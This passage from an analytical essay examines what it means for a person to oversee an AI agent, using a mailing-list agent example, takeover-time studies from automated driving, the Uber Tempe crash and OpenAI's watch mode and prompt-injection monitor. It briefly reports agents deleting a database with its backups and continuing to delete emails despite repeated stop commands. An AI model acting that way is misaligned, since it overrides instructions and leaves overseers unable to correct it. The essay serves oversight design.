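Someone with full access has a log or screen that shows what the agent is doing, though they may not be reading it. They can pause the agent, correct its plan, and undo what it has already done, for instance by restoring deleted records from a backup. They can also revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. This matters if the agent doesn't respond to an ordinary stop command, or if other copies are using the same login. Finally, they have the authority to use each of these controls, which a person can lack even when the controls work. For example, an employee might be free to pause an agent but need a manager's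 approval to cancel its login.

The mailing-list user could see the log, stop the agent and correct it. We don't know whether they could revoke its login, which might have been up to the company's IT department. They almost certainly couldn't undo the emails.

Even pausing and correcting cover a wide range of actions. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change to how an automated process behaves, after which the process continues. A system has "intervenability" if its interface supports the full variety of such changes and lets people observe what they need to make them well. Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require, which depends mostly on how much planning they involve. The table applies these levels to the mailing-list agent.

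| Level | What the person does | Example with the mailing-list agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process for a while | Pauses it until the video call ends |
| 2 | Takes over in detail, or changes one decision | Sorts the doubtful entries by hand, then lets it continue |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Tells it to keep all recent buyers during this run |
| 4 | Makes a change to find out what happens | Loosens the rule for duplicates to see which entries it catches |
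| 5 | Changes the rules for a future period or type of case | Forbids it to send messages for the rest of the week |
| 6 | Adjusts several connected processes, allowing for side effects | Delays this agent and another that uses the same list for invoices |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, not from experiments, so their order is only a plausible guess about effort. But the table shows that we learn little from knowing only that someone could have stopped the agent. A Level 1 pause at 09:31 would have required someone to notice the emails going out, whereas a Level 5 ban on sending, set at 09:10, would have prevented the emails while the user was on the call.

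An emergency stop is a crude substitute for these options. Restarting can be slow and expensive, so people tend to avoid using the stop. Herrmann also describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking assistant because it brakes unnecessarily when cars merge onto the highway in front of them, and who sometimes forget to switch it back on. He suggests a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and then restores it.

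That seems right for brakes, where the automation is the safety device, but it could be a bad design for an agent that sends emails. A user might pause the agent because something looks odd, then get distracted while investigating. If the pause expires by itself, the agent resumes with the problem unsolved and nobody watching. Herrmann's scheme also allows the person to decide when to resume, which would be safer for the email agent.

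### When the stop button is no use

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the overseer's capability and the feasibility of an intervention. Capability covers the overseer's authority, skills, willingness to act, understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. An intervention is feasible if it is available in the circumstances and would deal with the risk. Feasibility depends on factors such as the effort and cost of intervening, how urgent the matter is, and the harm a mistake might cause.

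Even a capable person may have no feasible way to intervene. If the mailing-list agent sends its 4,000 emails at a steady rate over 40 seconds, someone who stops it after ten seconds spares 3,000 customers. But if the agent hands the whole batch to an outside mailing service, the service may keep sending after the agent stops, in which case the stop button works but spares nobody. The user would need to cancel the batch at the service, which requires a separate login and knowing that the batch is there.

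Stopping an agent sometimes makes things worse. For example, an agent moving customer records to a new database might delete each group of records from the old one before it has finished writing that group to the new one. An abrupt stop could lose the group being moved. An overseer may rightly hesitate to stop the agent if they know this, or cause the loss if they don't. They need a way to pause the agent that lets it finish the current group first.

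In other cases intervention is feasible, but the person isn't capable of it. A night clerk might have a stop button but be told not to use it without first calling a manager, who is asleep during the clerk's shift. The company could still truthfully tell an auditor that a human was able to halt the agent at any time. Another employee might have full authority to stop the agent but not know which of its actions are normal, and so wait when they should intervene.

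A defender of the access test could answer that these people never had access, because access means working controls and real permission. This is a fair reply about the outside mailing service and the night clerk, but it doesn't help with the confused employee, who has both. It also makes the test harder to apply. The test was attractive partly because an auditor could apply it by reading a list of permissions. To establish whether the controls would have worked, the auditor has to know what the agent was doing, which other systems had taken over its work, and what the clerk's manager had said. Gaube and colleagues' idea of capability also includes willingness and awareness, so someone who meets all of their conditions has a good deal more than access.

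### Who else could have stopped it?

The strongest reason to doubt that access is enough is that too many people have it. Suppose an administrator at the user's company can cancel any agent's login, and a technician at the mailing service can suspend the company's account. Both are able and permitted to stop the emails, but neither has heard of the agent. If access makes a person an overseer, three people were overseeing the agent at 09:31, including these two.

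Much the same problem worried the Arizona appeal judges about impaired adults who own cars. Restricting the test to people who know that the agent is running would exclude the administrator and the technician, but not a user who started the agent, left the laptop open and went to bed. The test could also require that the user be awake, or that an alert could wake them. These additions are sensible, but they concern the person's state rather than their access, so adopting any of them means accepting that access alone is not enough.

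Access is still necessary, since a person who can't affect an agent even by alerting somebody else isn't overseeing it. But the overseer doesn't have to operate the controls directly. Gaube and colleagues allow an overseer to pass a risk they can't deal with to others, such as the system's developers. A phone number can therefore be enough if the person who answers has the controls and enough time to use them.

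An overseer also doesn't need every component of access, because one can make up for another. If the company's mail system had held all outgoing messages for half an hour, the user, who looked back at 09:45, could have cancelled all 4,000 emails, and the lapse of attention would have done no harm. For a company deciding what to build, a delay like that may well be more useful than a bigger stop button.

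The access test shows only that the mailing-list user was on standby at 09:31. If the agent was sending the emails itself, the user had a means of stopping it, but so did the administrator, so this doesn't show that the user was overseeing. It is also unclear whether the user could have clicked the button in time once the sending had begun. They would have had less than 40 seconds to turn from the call, find the log, understand what was happening and click.

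## How quickly must the person be able to take over?

The mailing-list user's 40 seconds are one case of a general condition. A person's access to an agent is only real if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm can't be undone

The right-hand side is the time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble, or from an alert if there is one, until it is too late to intervene.

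How late a person can take over depends on what people can still repair. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported failures of chatbots and agents. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. If the backups had survived, somebody could have restored the data hours later, and a slow reaction would have done much less harm. In 60 of the 695 cases, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those 60 the agent was leading the task instead of working step by step with a person. These counts include only reported failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But they fit the warning in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents whose actions are irreversible.

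### When has someone taken over?

Researchers have timed takeovers much more thoroughly with cars than with software agents. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself for a while and then asks the person to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. Takeover time is usually defined as the time from the request until the start of manual driving, a definition that comes from ISO 21959, an international standards document.

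Researchers define the start of manual driving in two ways. Some say it starts when the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands back on the wheel. Others say it starts with the driver's first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10 percent. Liang and colleagues use the second definition, partly because getting ready is close to a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations.

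Who counts as having taken over depends greatly on which moment marks the takeover. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, put 76 people in a simulator and had them read aloud from a tablet while the car drove. After a minute, the car detected a stationary vehicle 20 seconds ahead and prompted them to take over. The 39 older drivers, aged 60 to 81, had their eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 2.88 seconds on average. Their first deliberate input came after 4.33 seconds, and they signalled to change lane after 15.68 seconds. With four seconds' warning, the average older driver would have taken over in time if being in position is enough, but too late if a deliberate input is required.

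Neither reading shows that the driver knows what is going on. A driver can pass the 2-degree threshold by wrenching the wheel in a panic, and can fall short of it while watching the road and sensibly keeping the wheel steady. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads, lets a driver respond to a transition demand (the car's signal to take over) by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel also counts, but only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road ahead.

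In the simulator, older drivers made their first input after 4.36 seconds in fog and 4.46 seconds in clear weather, so by that measure fog did not delay their response. But in fog they had 26 collisions or critical encounters (coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision), against one in clear weather and rain combined. They could see only about 100 metres in fog, which a car doing 60 miles an hour covers in less than four seconds. The request to take over came so early that they took control well before they could see what they had to avoid.

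In a 2019 study, also with 76 drivers, Li, Blythe and colleagues concluded that 20 seconds was enough time to take over. That seems right if taking over means making a first input. The drivers in the fog also had 20 seconds, and most of them presumably made that input well within that time.

### What makes people slower or faster

The largest collection of these measurements is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

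To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hand. The table gives the average difference for each comparison. Averages marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
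| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with nothing else to do* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic around* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only* | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Any request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
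| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds faster |

The first row matters most for interpreting the others. People take longer to take over when they are given more time, because they check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they start driving. The highest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60. Those drivers may not have needed 20 seconds, because we can't tell from the measured time whether someone who responded slowly couldn't have been faster or only saw no reason to hurry.

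A fast response isn't necessarily a good one. Zhang and colleagues point out that in some studies, drivers under pressure reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. The older drivers in the fog experiment were slower than the younger ones, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. One explanation they offer is that older people may drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

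Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, for which they calculated an average takeover time of just 1.14 seconds. The table is therefore better evidence of what slows people down than of how many seconds they will need on a real road.

### Why the average isn't enough

If half of all drivers need more than four seconds to take over, a four-second budget is too short for them. Anyone choosing a time budget has to know about the slow responders, and there are more of them than an average suggests. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed to the right, meaning most people respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer.

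The older drivers who were reading make a useful example. Their average was 4.33 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.84. Suppose that their times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form an ordinary bell curve. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of those logarithms:

- σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 ÷ 4.33)²) ≈ 0.166, so σ ≈ 0.407
- μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.383, which puts the median at about 4.0 seconds
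- the 95th percentile is e^(μ + 1.645σ) ≈ 7.8 seconds
- 10 seconds lies (ln(10) − μ) ÷ σ ≈ 2.26 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and about 1.2 percent of drivers take longer than that

So one driver in 20 would need nearly twice the average time, and about one in 80 would need more than 10 seconds. If the times themselves had formed a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, only about one in 1,000 would have needed more than 10 seconds.

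The result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fits the averages of different studies better than a bell curve does, but that isn't direct evidence about individual drivers within one study. They also found that the mean was typically 12.3 percent higher than the median in 14 studies that reported both. A lognormal curve with that gap and the same 4.33-second mean would put about 2.4 percent of drivers above 10 seconds, twice as many as the bell curve does.

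Under UN Regulation No. 157, if the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the car must make a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a halt with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting this manoeuvre. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and must make the demand more insistent after four seconds at most. At four seconds, about half of these older drivers would not yet have made an input.

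The car starts to stop for the 1.2 percent who take longer than 10 seconds, and they can still take over while it does, so they don't all crash. The 10 seconds aren't guaranteed, because a car with a severe failure may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

The true share of slow drivers may also be higher. The people in the simulator had been told to take over as soon as they received the request, and the car had been driving for only a minute. Some people never respond, and Zhang and colleagues note that studies leave them out of the average. Being asleep differs in kind from reading, so a curve fitted to drivers who were reading won't predict how a sleeping driver responds. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis can't establish what time budget is safe.

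### Too little time and too much

The studies that Liang and colleagues compare disagree on how much time to give drivers to take over, with recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but one study found that drivers given that long had a poor grasp of the situation, and another found that it might not be enough for most people in real conditions. A third found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour but too long at 80.

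Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits everyone. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation, then add a buffer. In ten of the studies they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, but the recommended budgets allowed another 6 seconds. On those figures, drivers make their first deliberate input less than a third of the way through the time they need, and they need the rest to work out what to do and do it safely.

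They also propose that results follow an upside-down U as the time budget grows. People overreact or crash when the budget is too short, do better with more time up to a point, and then do slightly worse. The improvement is well supported, but the later decline is less certain, because their idea of a good result includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect safety to stay high even when the budget is needlessly long. They present the curve as a starting point for experiments. A long budget could still plausibly be dangerous, because a driver who gets a request and sees nothing wrong may dismiss it as a false alarm.

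### From cars to software agents

Neither 2.72 seconds nor even 10 is a sound estimate of the time a person needs to take over from a software agent. In most of these experiments the car alerted the driver that it needed help, so noticing took almost no time. An agent gives no such alert when it hasn't detected its own mistake. The mailing-list agent didn't detect that it was emailing the wrong people, so the takeover time has to be counted from the first email.

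Drivers can also more easily understand what they are taking over, because they have driven before and can see most of what they need to know through the windscreen. Someone who returns to an agent after an hour may have to read hundreds of steps to learn what it has changed and why.

Researchers have only begun to study how long people need to understand an agent's work. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who regularly leave agents to work alone. The participant with the shortest runs, of 5 to 30 minutes, reported needing 30 minutes to an hour to make sense of each, apparently longer than the agent spent doing the work. Two participants whose runs could last more than 19 hours reported needing at least two hours. These are people's own estimates, and understanding a piece of research takes more work than spotting a mistake in it.

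Extra time is not much help to an overseer who can't make sense of an agent's log, but a better display might be. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) gave participants logs from coding agents that had failed and asked what had gone wrong. From the raw logs, technical users found the root cause 42 percent of the time and non-technical users 18 percent. With diagrams, explanations and suggested fixes from a purpose-built tool, these figures rose to 89 and 76 percent, and people understood the failures 2.8 times faster.

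Other experiments are small. *AgentGUI* (2026) timed eight people looking up facts about what agents had done, and *AgentStepper* (2026) had 12 people interpret agents' records and look for bugs. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) measured speed and accuracy on ten recorded runs, with one multiple-choice question about each. All of this work concerns past runs, so it doesn't show how many seconds somebody needs to understand an agent that is still working and correct it before its next step.

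People can often stop a software agent before they understand what is wrong, which is a big advantage over cars. Pausing an agent that is sorting a mailing list is usually harmless, but stopping a car suddenly in the fast lane is dangerous. A person may therefore need only a few seconds to stop an agent, even if correcting it would take an hour. Stopping first works only if the person recognises that something might be wrong, the agent obeys, and the abrupt stop does no damage. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent began deleting the emails in an inbox and carried on despite repeated commands to stop.

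### The 40 seconds

In the email run, every second of delay meant emails to another 100 customers, so there was no single moment at which it became too late. Nobody has timed the steps for a case like this, so the following numbers are only illustrative. They assume that the agent sent the emails itself and would have stopped when told to.

A user who had been reading the log continuously might have stopped the agent within ten seconds, sparing 3,000 customers. If they had been on the call but a loud alert had sounded at the first email, they might have needed 25 seconds to break off, find the log and stop it, sparing 1,500.

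If the person had glanced at the log every two minutes, and needed ten seconds after each glance to understand it and click, a glance would have helped only if it came in the first 30 seconds of the sending. The chance of that was one in four. Averaged over all possible start times, they would have spared about 375 of the 4,000 customers, which is few for someone who believes they are monitoring the agent.

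The actual case was worse because there was no alert and the user didn't look back until 09:45. Just noticing the error took 14 minutes, and the user had only 40 seconds to act. The stop button worked and was one click away, but it gave the user no real ability to intervene in this error.

Helping the person react faster, with an alert or a clearer log, would have made the condition easier to meet. So would giving them more time, for example by holding outgoing mail for half an hour. A log that listed messages before the agent sent them would also have let the person start checking sooner. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which nobody saw a trading agent's queued instructions until about $106,200 had left the account.

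A hold like that helps slow responders as well as fast ones, and nobody has to predict how quickly someone will react on a given day. The drawback is that legitimate emails go out half an hour late, which hardly matters for a newsletter but might for a password reset.

The time a person has to take over also depends on the error. If the same agent had been removing a few valuable customers from the list each day, and a backup had kept every version, a user who checked its work on Friday afternoons could have restored them. That user could take over in time to correct slow, reversible mistakes, but not to stop a burst of 4,000 emails. A company that says its staff can always take over from an agent in time should therefore be able to say which errors it means and how long its slowest staff member would take.

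## Does the person have to be watching?

Under an attention test, a person oversees an agent only while monitoring it, which means following what it does closely enough to notice a problem without an alert. The mailing-list user did this on and off until 09:20 but not at 09:31, so on this test nobody was overseeing the agent when it sent the emails. That seems sensible, since nobody caught the error. But people look after many things without watching them. A hotel porter can read a novel at the front desk and still be minding the entrance, as long as there is a bell he would hear.

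The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, relied on this difference between monitoring and being receptive to an alert in their 2022 joint report, *Automated vehicles*. They used an example from SAE International's taxonomy, in which someone who becomes aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone has not necessarily been monitoring it. The person may have been cooking or asleep, and only needs to be within earshot and able to respond.

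The mailing-list user may well have been receptive at 09:31. They were awake, at the right computer, and would probably have looked up if something had beeped. But nothing was set to beep when the agent started sending emails, so being receptive made no difference.

Monitoring can also be incomplete. The taxonomy separates monitoring the road, monitoring the vehicle for faults such as a burst tyre, and monitoring how well the automated system drives. For an agent, these correspond roughly to the accounts it works on, the software it runs on, and the decisions it makes. A user who sees that the progress bar is still moving has checked only that the software is running.

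### Why the Law Commissions wouldn't rely on watching

The Law Commissions proposed the 2024 Act's requirement that a self-driving car be safe with nobody monitoring it, partly because of what they called the "problem of passivity". People find it harder to watch a task than to do it, and a driver whose eyes and mind have wandered from the road can do little about an imminent collision. A fairly reliable system can make this worse, because it may fail often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep the driver alert.

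Simulator experiments support them. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later when supervising the car than when driving it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* concludes that drivers are generally unsuited to monitoring partial automation if they have to recognise the danger themselves.

The other reason was that it would be unfair to legally allow people to stop paying attention and then blame them for what they fail to notice. The Law Commissions therefore wanted a sharp line between cars that need watching and cars that don't, even though the technology changes gradually from one to the other. They wrote that "humans either pay attention or they do not". This is doubtful as psychology, since someone can half-listen to a meeting, but it makes more sense as a rule for assigning blame,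 because a driver needs to know in advance whether looking away is allowed.

The Law Commissions applied the principle strictly. Under German law, the driver may look away but is expected to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that they must. In France, the person is expected to make way for emergency vehicles, and under SAE's taxonomy they are expected to react to a burst tyre. The Commissions rejected all three expectations because someone who isn't watching the road may miss a sign, and someone playing loud music may miss a siren. They also suspected that lists of events the person must respond to would be based on the car's limitations rather than on what a distracted person could do, and that manufacturers could use these lists to blame users for the system's failures.

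The Law Commissions at first would have let a car count as self-driving even if someone was watching it through a remote screen. They changed their minds after many of the people they consulted objected that it shouldn't matter whether the person watching is inside or outside the car.

### Looking straight at the obstacle

Drivers can crash into something they are looking at, so getting people to look is not the only difficulty. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the car in front changed lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

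In two of the experiments, which had 76 drivers in total, the automation did not respond to the obstacle, so the driver had to steer or brake. The researchers had warned the drivers that this could happen, 16 through written instructions and 60 through classroom training, with objects in the lane among the examples of when to intervene. Reminders to pay attention, given when drivers looked away for too long or too often, kept their eyes on the road. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

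In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed video of the same 76 drives. The obstacle came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it. The car in front then hid it, moving aside when the obstacle was about three seconds away. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never had their hands on the wheel, around half never steered, and none braked.

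Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could take their hands off. Among drivers with the same training, those who had to hold the wheel typically started to steer 1.31 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the others 1.58 seconds before. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Trust was much better at distinguishing the drivers who crashed from those who didn't. After the drive, Pipkorn and colleagues asked each person how much they had trusted the automation to deal with the obstacle. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, and none of the other 30 did. This doesn't prove that trust caused the crashes, because people gave their ratings afterwards, when those who had crashed had a reason to say they had expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

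Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same moment, typically about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the low-trust drivers steered 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.10 seconds before. The timing suggests that the high-trust drivers noticed the obstacle just as early but waited for the car to act. In an earlier analysis of the same drives, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

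So where someone is looking is decent evidence that they could see a problem, but not that they understood it was theirs to solve. The same could easily happen with an agent. Suppose the mailing-list user had been reading the log at 09:31 and seen "sending to 4,000 recipients". If the agent had done everything right for half an hour, they might well have assumed the emails were part of the plan.

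Gaze is more informative over a longer period. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) looked at the whole drive for 54 of the participants. The drivers who went on to crash tended to look less at the road ahead, to keep their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, or to respond slowly to reminders. Combining all three patterns identified these drivers very well, but the researchers developed the method on the same drives, so it may do less well with new drivers. A camera that recorded only whether someone was facing forward would have counted the unusually concentrated gaze as good behaviour.

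### What attention checks detect

Nobody can measure attention directly, so car makers usually monitor the driver's hands, eyes, and responses to prompts, and hope that these reflect attention.

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) lists Audi, BMW, Mercedes, Tesla and Volvo as makers that used a hand on the wheel as their main check. Cars often detect the hand by measuring torque, the slight twisting force it puts on the wheel. A weight can produce torque too, and in 2018 NHTSA ordered the company behind Autopilot Buddy, a weight that clipped onto a Tesla's steering wheel, to stop selling it. The check can also wrongly flag an attentive driver. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that the car told them to hold the wheel when they were already holding it.

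Cabrall and colleagues did find a benefit from holding the wheel. In a simple desktop simulator, they gave students a memory game on a laptop while the automation drove, then had it drive straight at a fallen tree. Ten of the 13 students with their hands off the wheel didn't respond, compared with two of the 13 who had a hand on it. When a stalled motorcycle appeared a minute later, two in each group didn't respond, probably because the students had come to expect trouble after the tree. Both groups looked away about equally often, so holding the wheel seems to have made students readier to steer without making them watch more.

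This result is compatible with the test-track experiments. A hand on the wheel may help a distracted person respond once they see the danger, but it does little for someone already looking at it who expects the car to handle it. The simulator drives lasted under three minutes and only 26 students took part in this comparison, so we should be cautious about relying on it. Pipkorn and colleagues also suggest that hands on the wheel might help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way and the driver corrects it by reflex.

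Cameras that track the driver's head and eyes can detect someone reading a phone, which a torque sensor can't. But the drivers who crashed on the test track were looking ahead, so a camera checking where they were looking at that moment wouldn't have flagged them.

A periodic prompt asks the person to press a button or touch the wheel within a few seconds. A response shows that they were receptive to the prompt, but they can respond out of habit and then go back to watching a film. Their response time may be more informative, since Tivesten and colleagues found that slow responses to reminders were one of the warning signs. Prompts also change the behavior they are meant to measure, because they get people to look at the road, at least briefly.

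Planting errors in an agent's work, as already recommended for financial firms, is a more direct check because it tests whether the person notices a mistake. But it takes more work than checking whether a window is open, and a person who expects planted errors may watch more carefully than usual.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

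The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that Vasquez had been looking at her personal phone on and off throughout the trip. She looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The board said the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system.

The board also criticised Uber at length. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, so that it wouldn't brake hard at false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. A few months earlier, it had also cut the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely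 checked the footage. The board said that Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to deal with their growing complacency had contributed to the death.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

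The alert came about a fifth of a second before the impact. The average takeover time across the driving experiments was 2.72 seconds, so even a perfectly receptive person could not have responded in time. Only someone already watching the road had a realistic chance of saving Herzberg. Uber's arrangement therefore depended entirely on monitoring, which the Law Commissions later thought it unwise to rely on.

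The attention test plausibly explains why the crash happened, because nobody was watching when it mattered. It is much worse at explaining blame, because the case against Vasquez made sense only if overseeing the car was still her job while she looked at her phone.

She was also in a different position from someone legally allowed to ignore their car. Uber had told her to watch, so blaming her wasn't unfair in the way that worried the Law Commissions. But a company that knows people are bad at passive watching, and still makes it the main safeguard, shares the responsibility when the watching fails.

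### Watch mode

Watch mode, a feature of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, was probably the closest thing to an attention check for AI agents. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that in a test of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors that were at least a nuisance. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person.

On certain websites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email services, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page. The user could come back and let it continue. If the mailing-list agent had been using an email account in watch mode, it would probably have paused soon after 09:20, when the user turned to the call. The 4,000 emails would still have been unsent when the user looked back at 09:45.

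Watch mode had an advantage over most checks in cars because a failed check stopped the work instead of just producing a warning. But it detected only that someone was present and active on the page. A user could keep the page open and nudge the mouse now and then while reading their phone. Someone reading every line without touching anything might look inactive. Even a user who was watching might let a mistake through, like the drivers who stared at the obstacle as they hit it.

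OpenAI kept watch mode for a while. A later version of Operator, which used OpenAI's o3 model, still required it on high-risk sites. So did ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025. Once ChatGPT agent entered a sensitive context, such as a bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company "may revisit this". The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser also paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

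Those products are gone. OpenAI has retired Atlas, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* now sends people to ChatGPT Work, a newer product for longer tasks. ChatGPT Work can use a browser on a remote computer, and it keeps going after the user leaves the conversation or turns off their phone. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation of a consequential action, but doesn't mention a pause when the user stops watching. The page also gives the good advice to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site, but someone who has closed their computer can't follow it.

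OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, are always on. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. It would be unreasonable to require users to watch a dot all day, though OpenAI could still require them to watch while it uses particular sites.

Google moved in the same direction with its own browser agent, Project Mariner. When Google introduced it in December 2024, Mariner could act only in the active browser tab, so the user could see what it was doing. By May 2025 Google had moved it to computers in the cloud, where it could handle up to ten tasks at once, too many for a person to follow as closely as one.

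### If you have to watch, why delegate?

The obvious commercial reason for these changes is that people use agents to save time. Someone who has to watch throughout while an agent spends 30 minutes on a task they could do in 20 would be better off doing it themselves. Futurism, a technology news site, compared using Operator to supervising a grandparent on Facebook.

This is a good objection to constant watching, but a weaker one to watching only the risky parts, which is what watch mode required. A user who ignored an agent for 25 minutes while it compared products, then watched for five while it filled in the payment form, would still save most of the time. It is hard to know beforehand which five minutes matter, though, because an agent can also do damage on a site that nobody thought to put on the list.

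The more ambitious answer is to replace watching with alerts. The user does something else, and the agent or another system calls them when they are needed. The user's oversight then depends on how reliable the alerts are. A smoke alarm lets people sleep safely only if it goes off when there is smoke, and one that missed a third of fires would not be good enough. Futurism quoted an early Operator user who complained that the agent "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

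An agent can't report a mistake it hasn't detected, so it is more dependable to have the agent alert the user before certain kinds of action, whether or not it has noticed a problem. For example, an agent that has to ask before sending any email doesn't have to detect that a particular email is wrong.

Even this isn't perfectly reliable. In a test covering 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have, according to OpenAI. Suppose that a job includes ten such actions and that each has an independent 8 percent chance of going ahead without a request. The chance that at least one does so is

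1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

So a user who relied on being asked would have a slightly less than even chance of being asked every time. Most of the unannounced actions would be harmless, because the agent usually gets things right. ChatGPT agent also did better where the stakes were higher. It scored 91 percent overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, but 99.9 percent for high-stakes communications and 100 percent for financial transactions. At those rates, waiting for an alert before a payment seems reasonable.

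Users can weaken the alerts, however. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* explains that ChatGPT Work has a setting that lets the AI decide whether an action needs the user's permission. An agent may also alert the user without pausing. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent could sometimes carry on if the user didn't respond to a request for feedback.

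Alternatively, a separate system can raise the alarm. Operator had a monitor that looked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email to hijack an agent. OpenAI reports that the monitor caught 99 percent of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly flagged only 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. Avoiding false alarms matters almost as much as catching attacks, because people learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong. After one round of testing turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share the monitor caught from 79 to 99 percent in a day, but until then it had been missing about a fifth of them. The monitor also looked only for attacks, not for ordinary mistakes like emailing the wrong customers.

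A much simpler alarm would have been enough for the mailing list. The company's mail system could have held any message to more than 50 people and rung the user's phone until they approved or cancelled it. A fixed rule like that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, although somebody has to think of the danger in advance. With such a rule, the user could have stayed on the call and still had a fair claim to be overseeing the agent's emails, if their phone was on and they would have interrupted the call to answer it. There was no such rule, so the user, who wasn't watching, wasn't overseeing the emails.

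## Does a recent intervention show that someone is overseeing?

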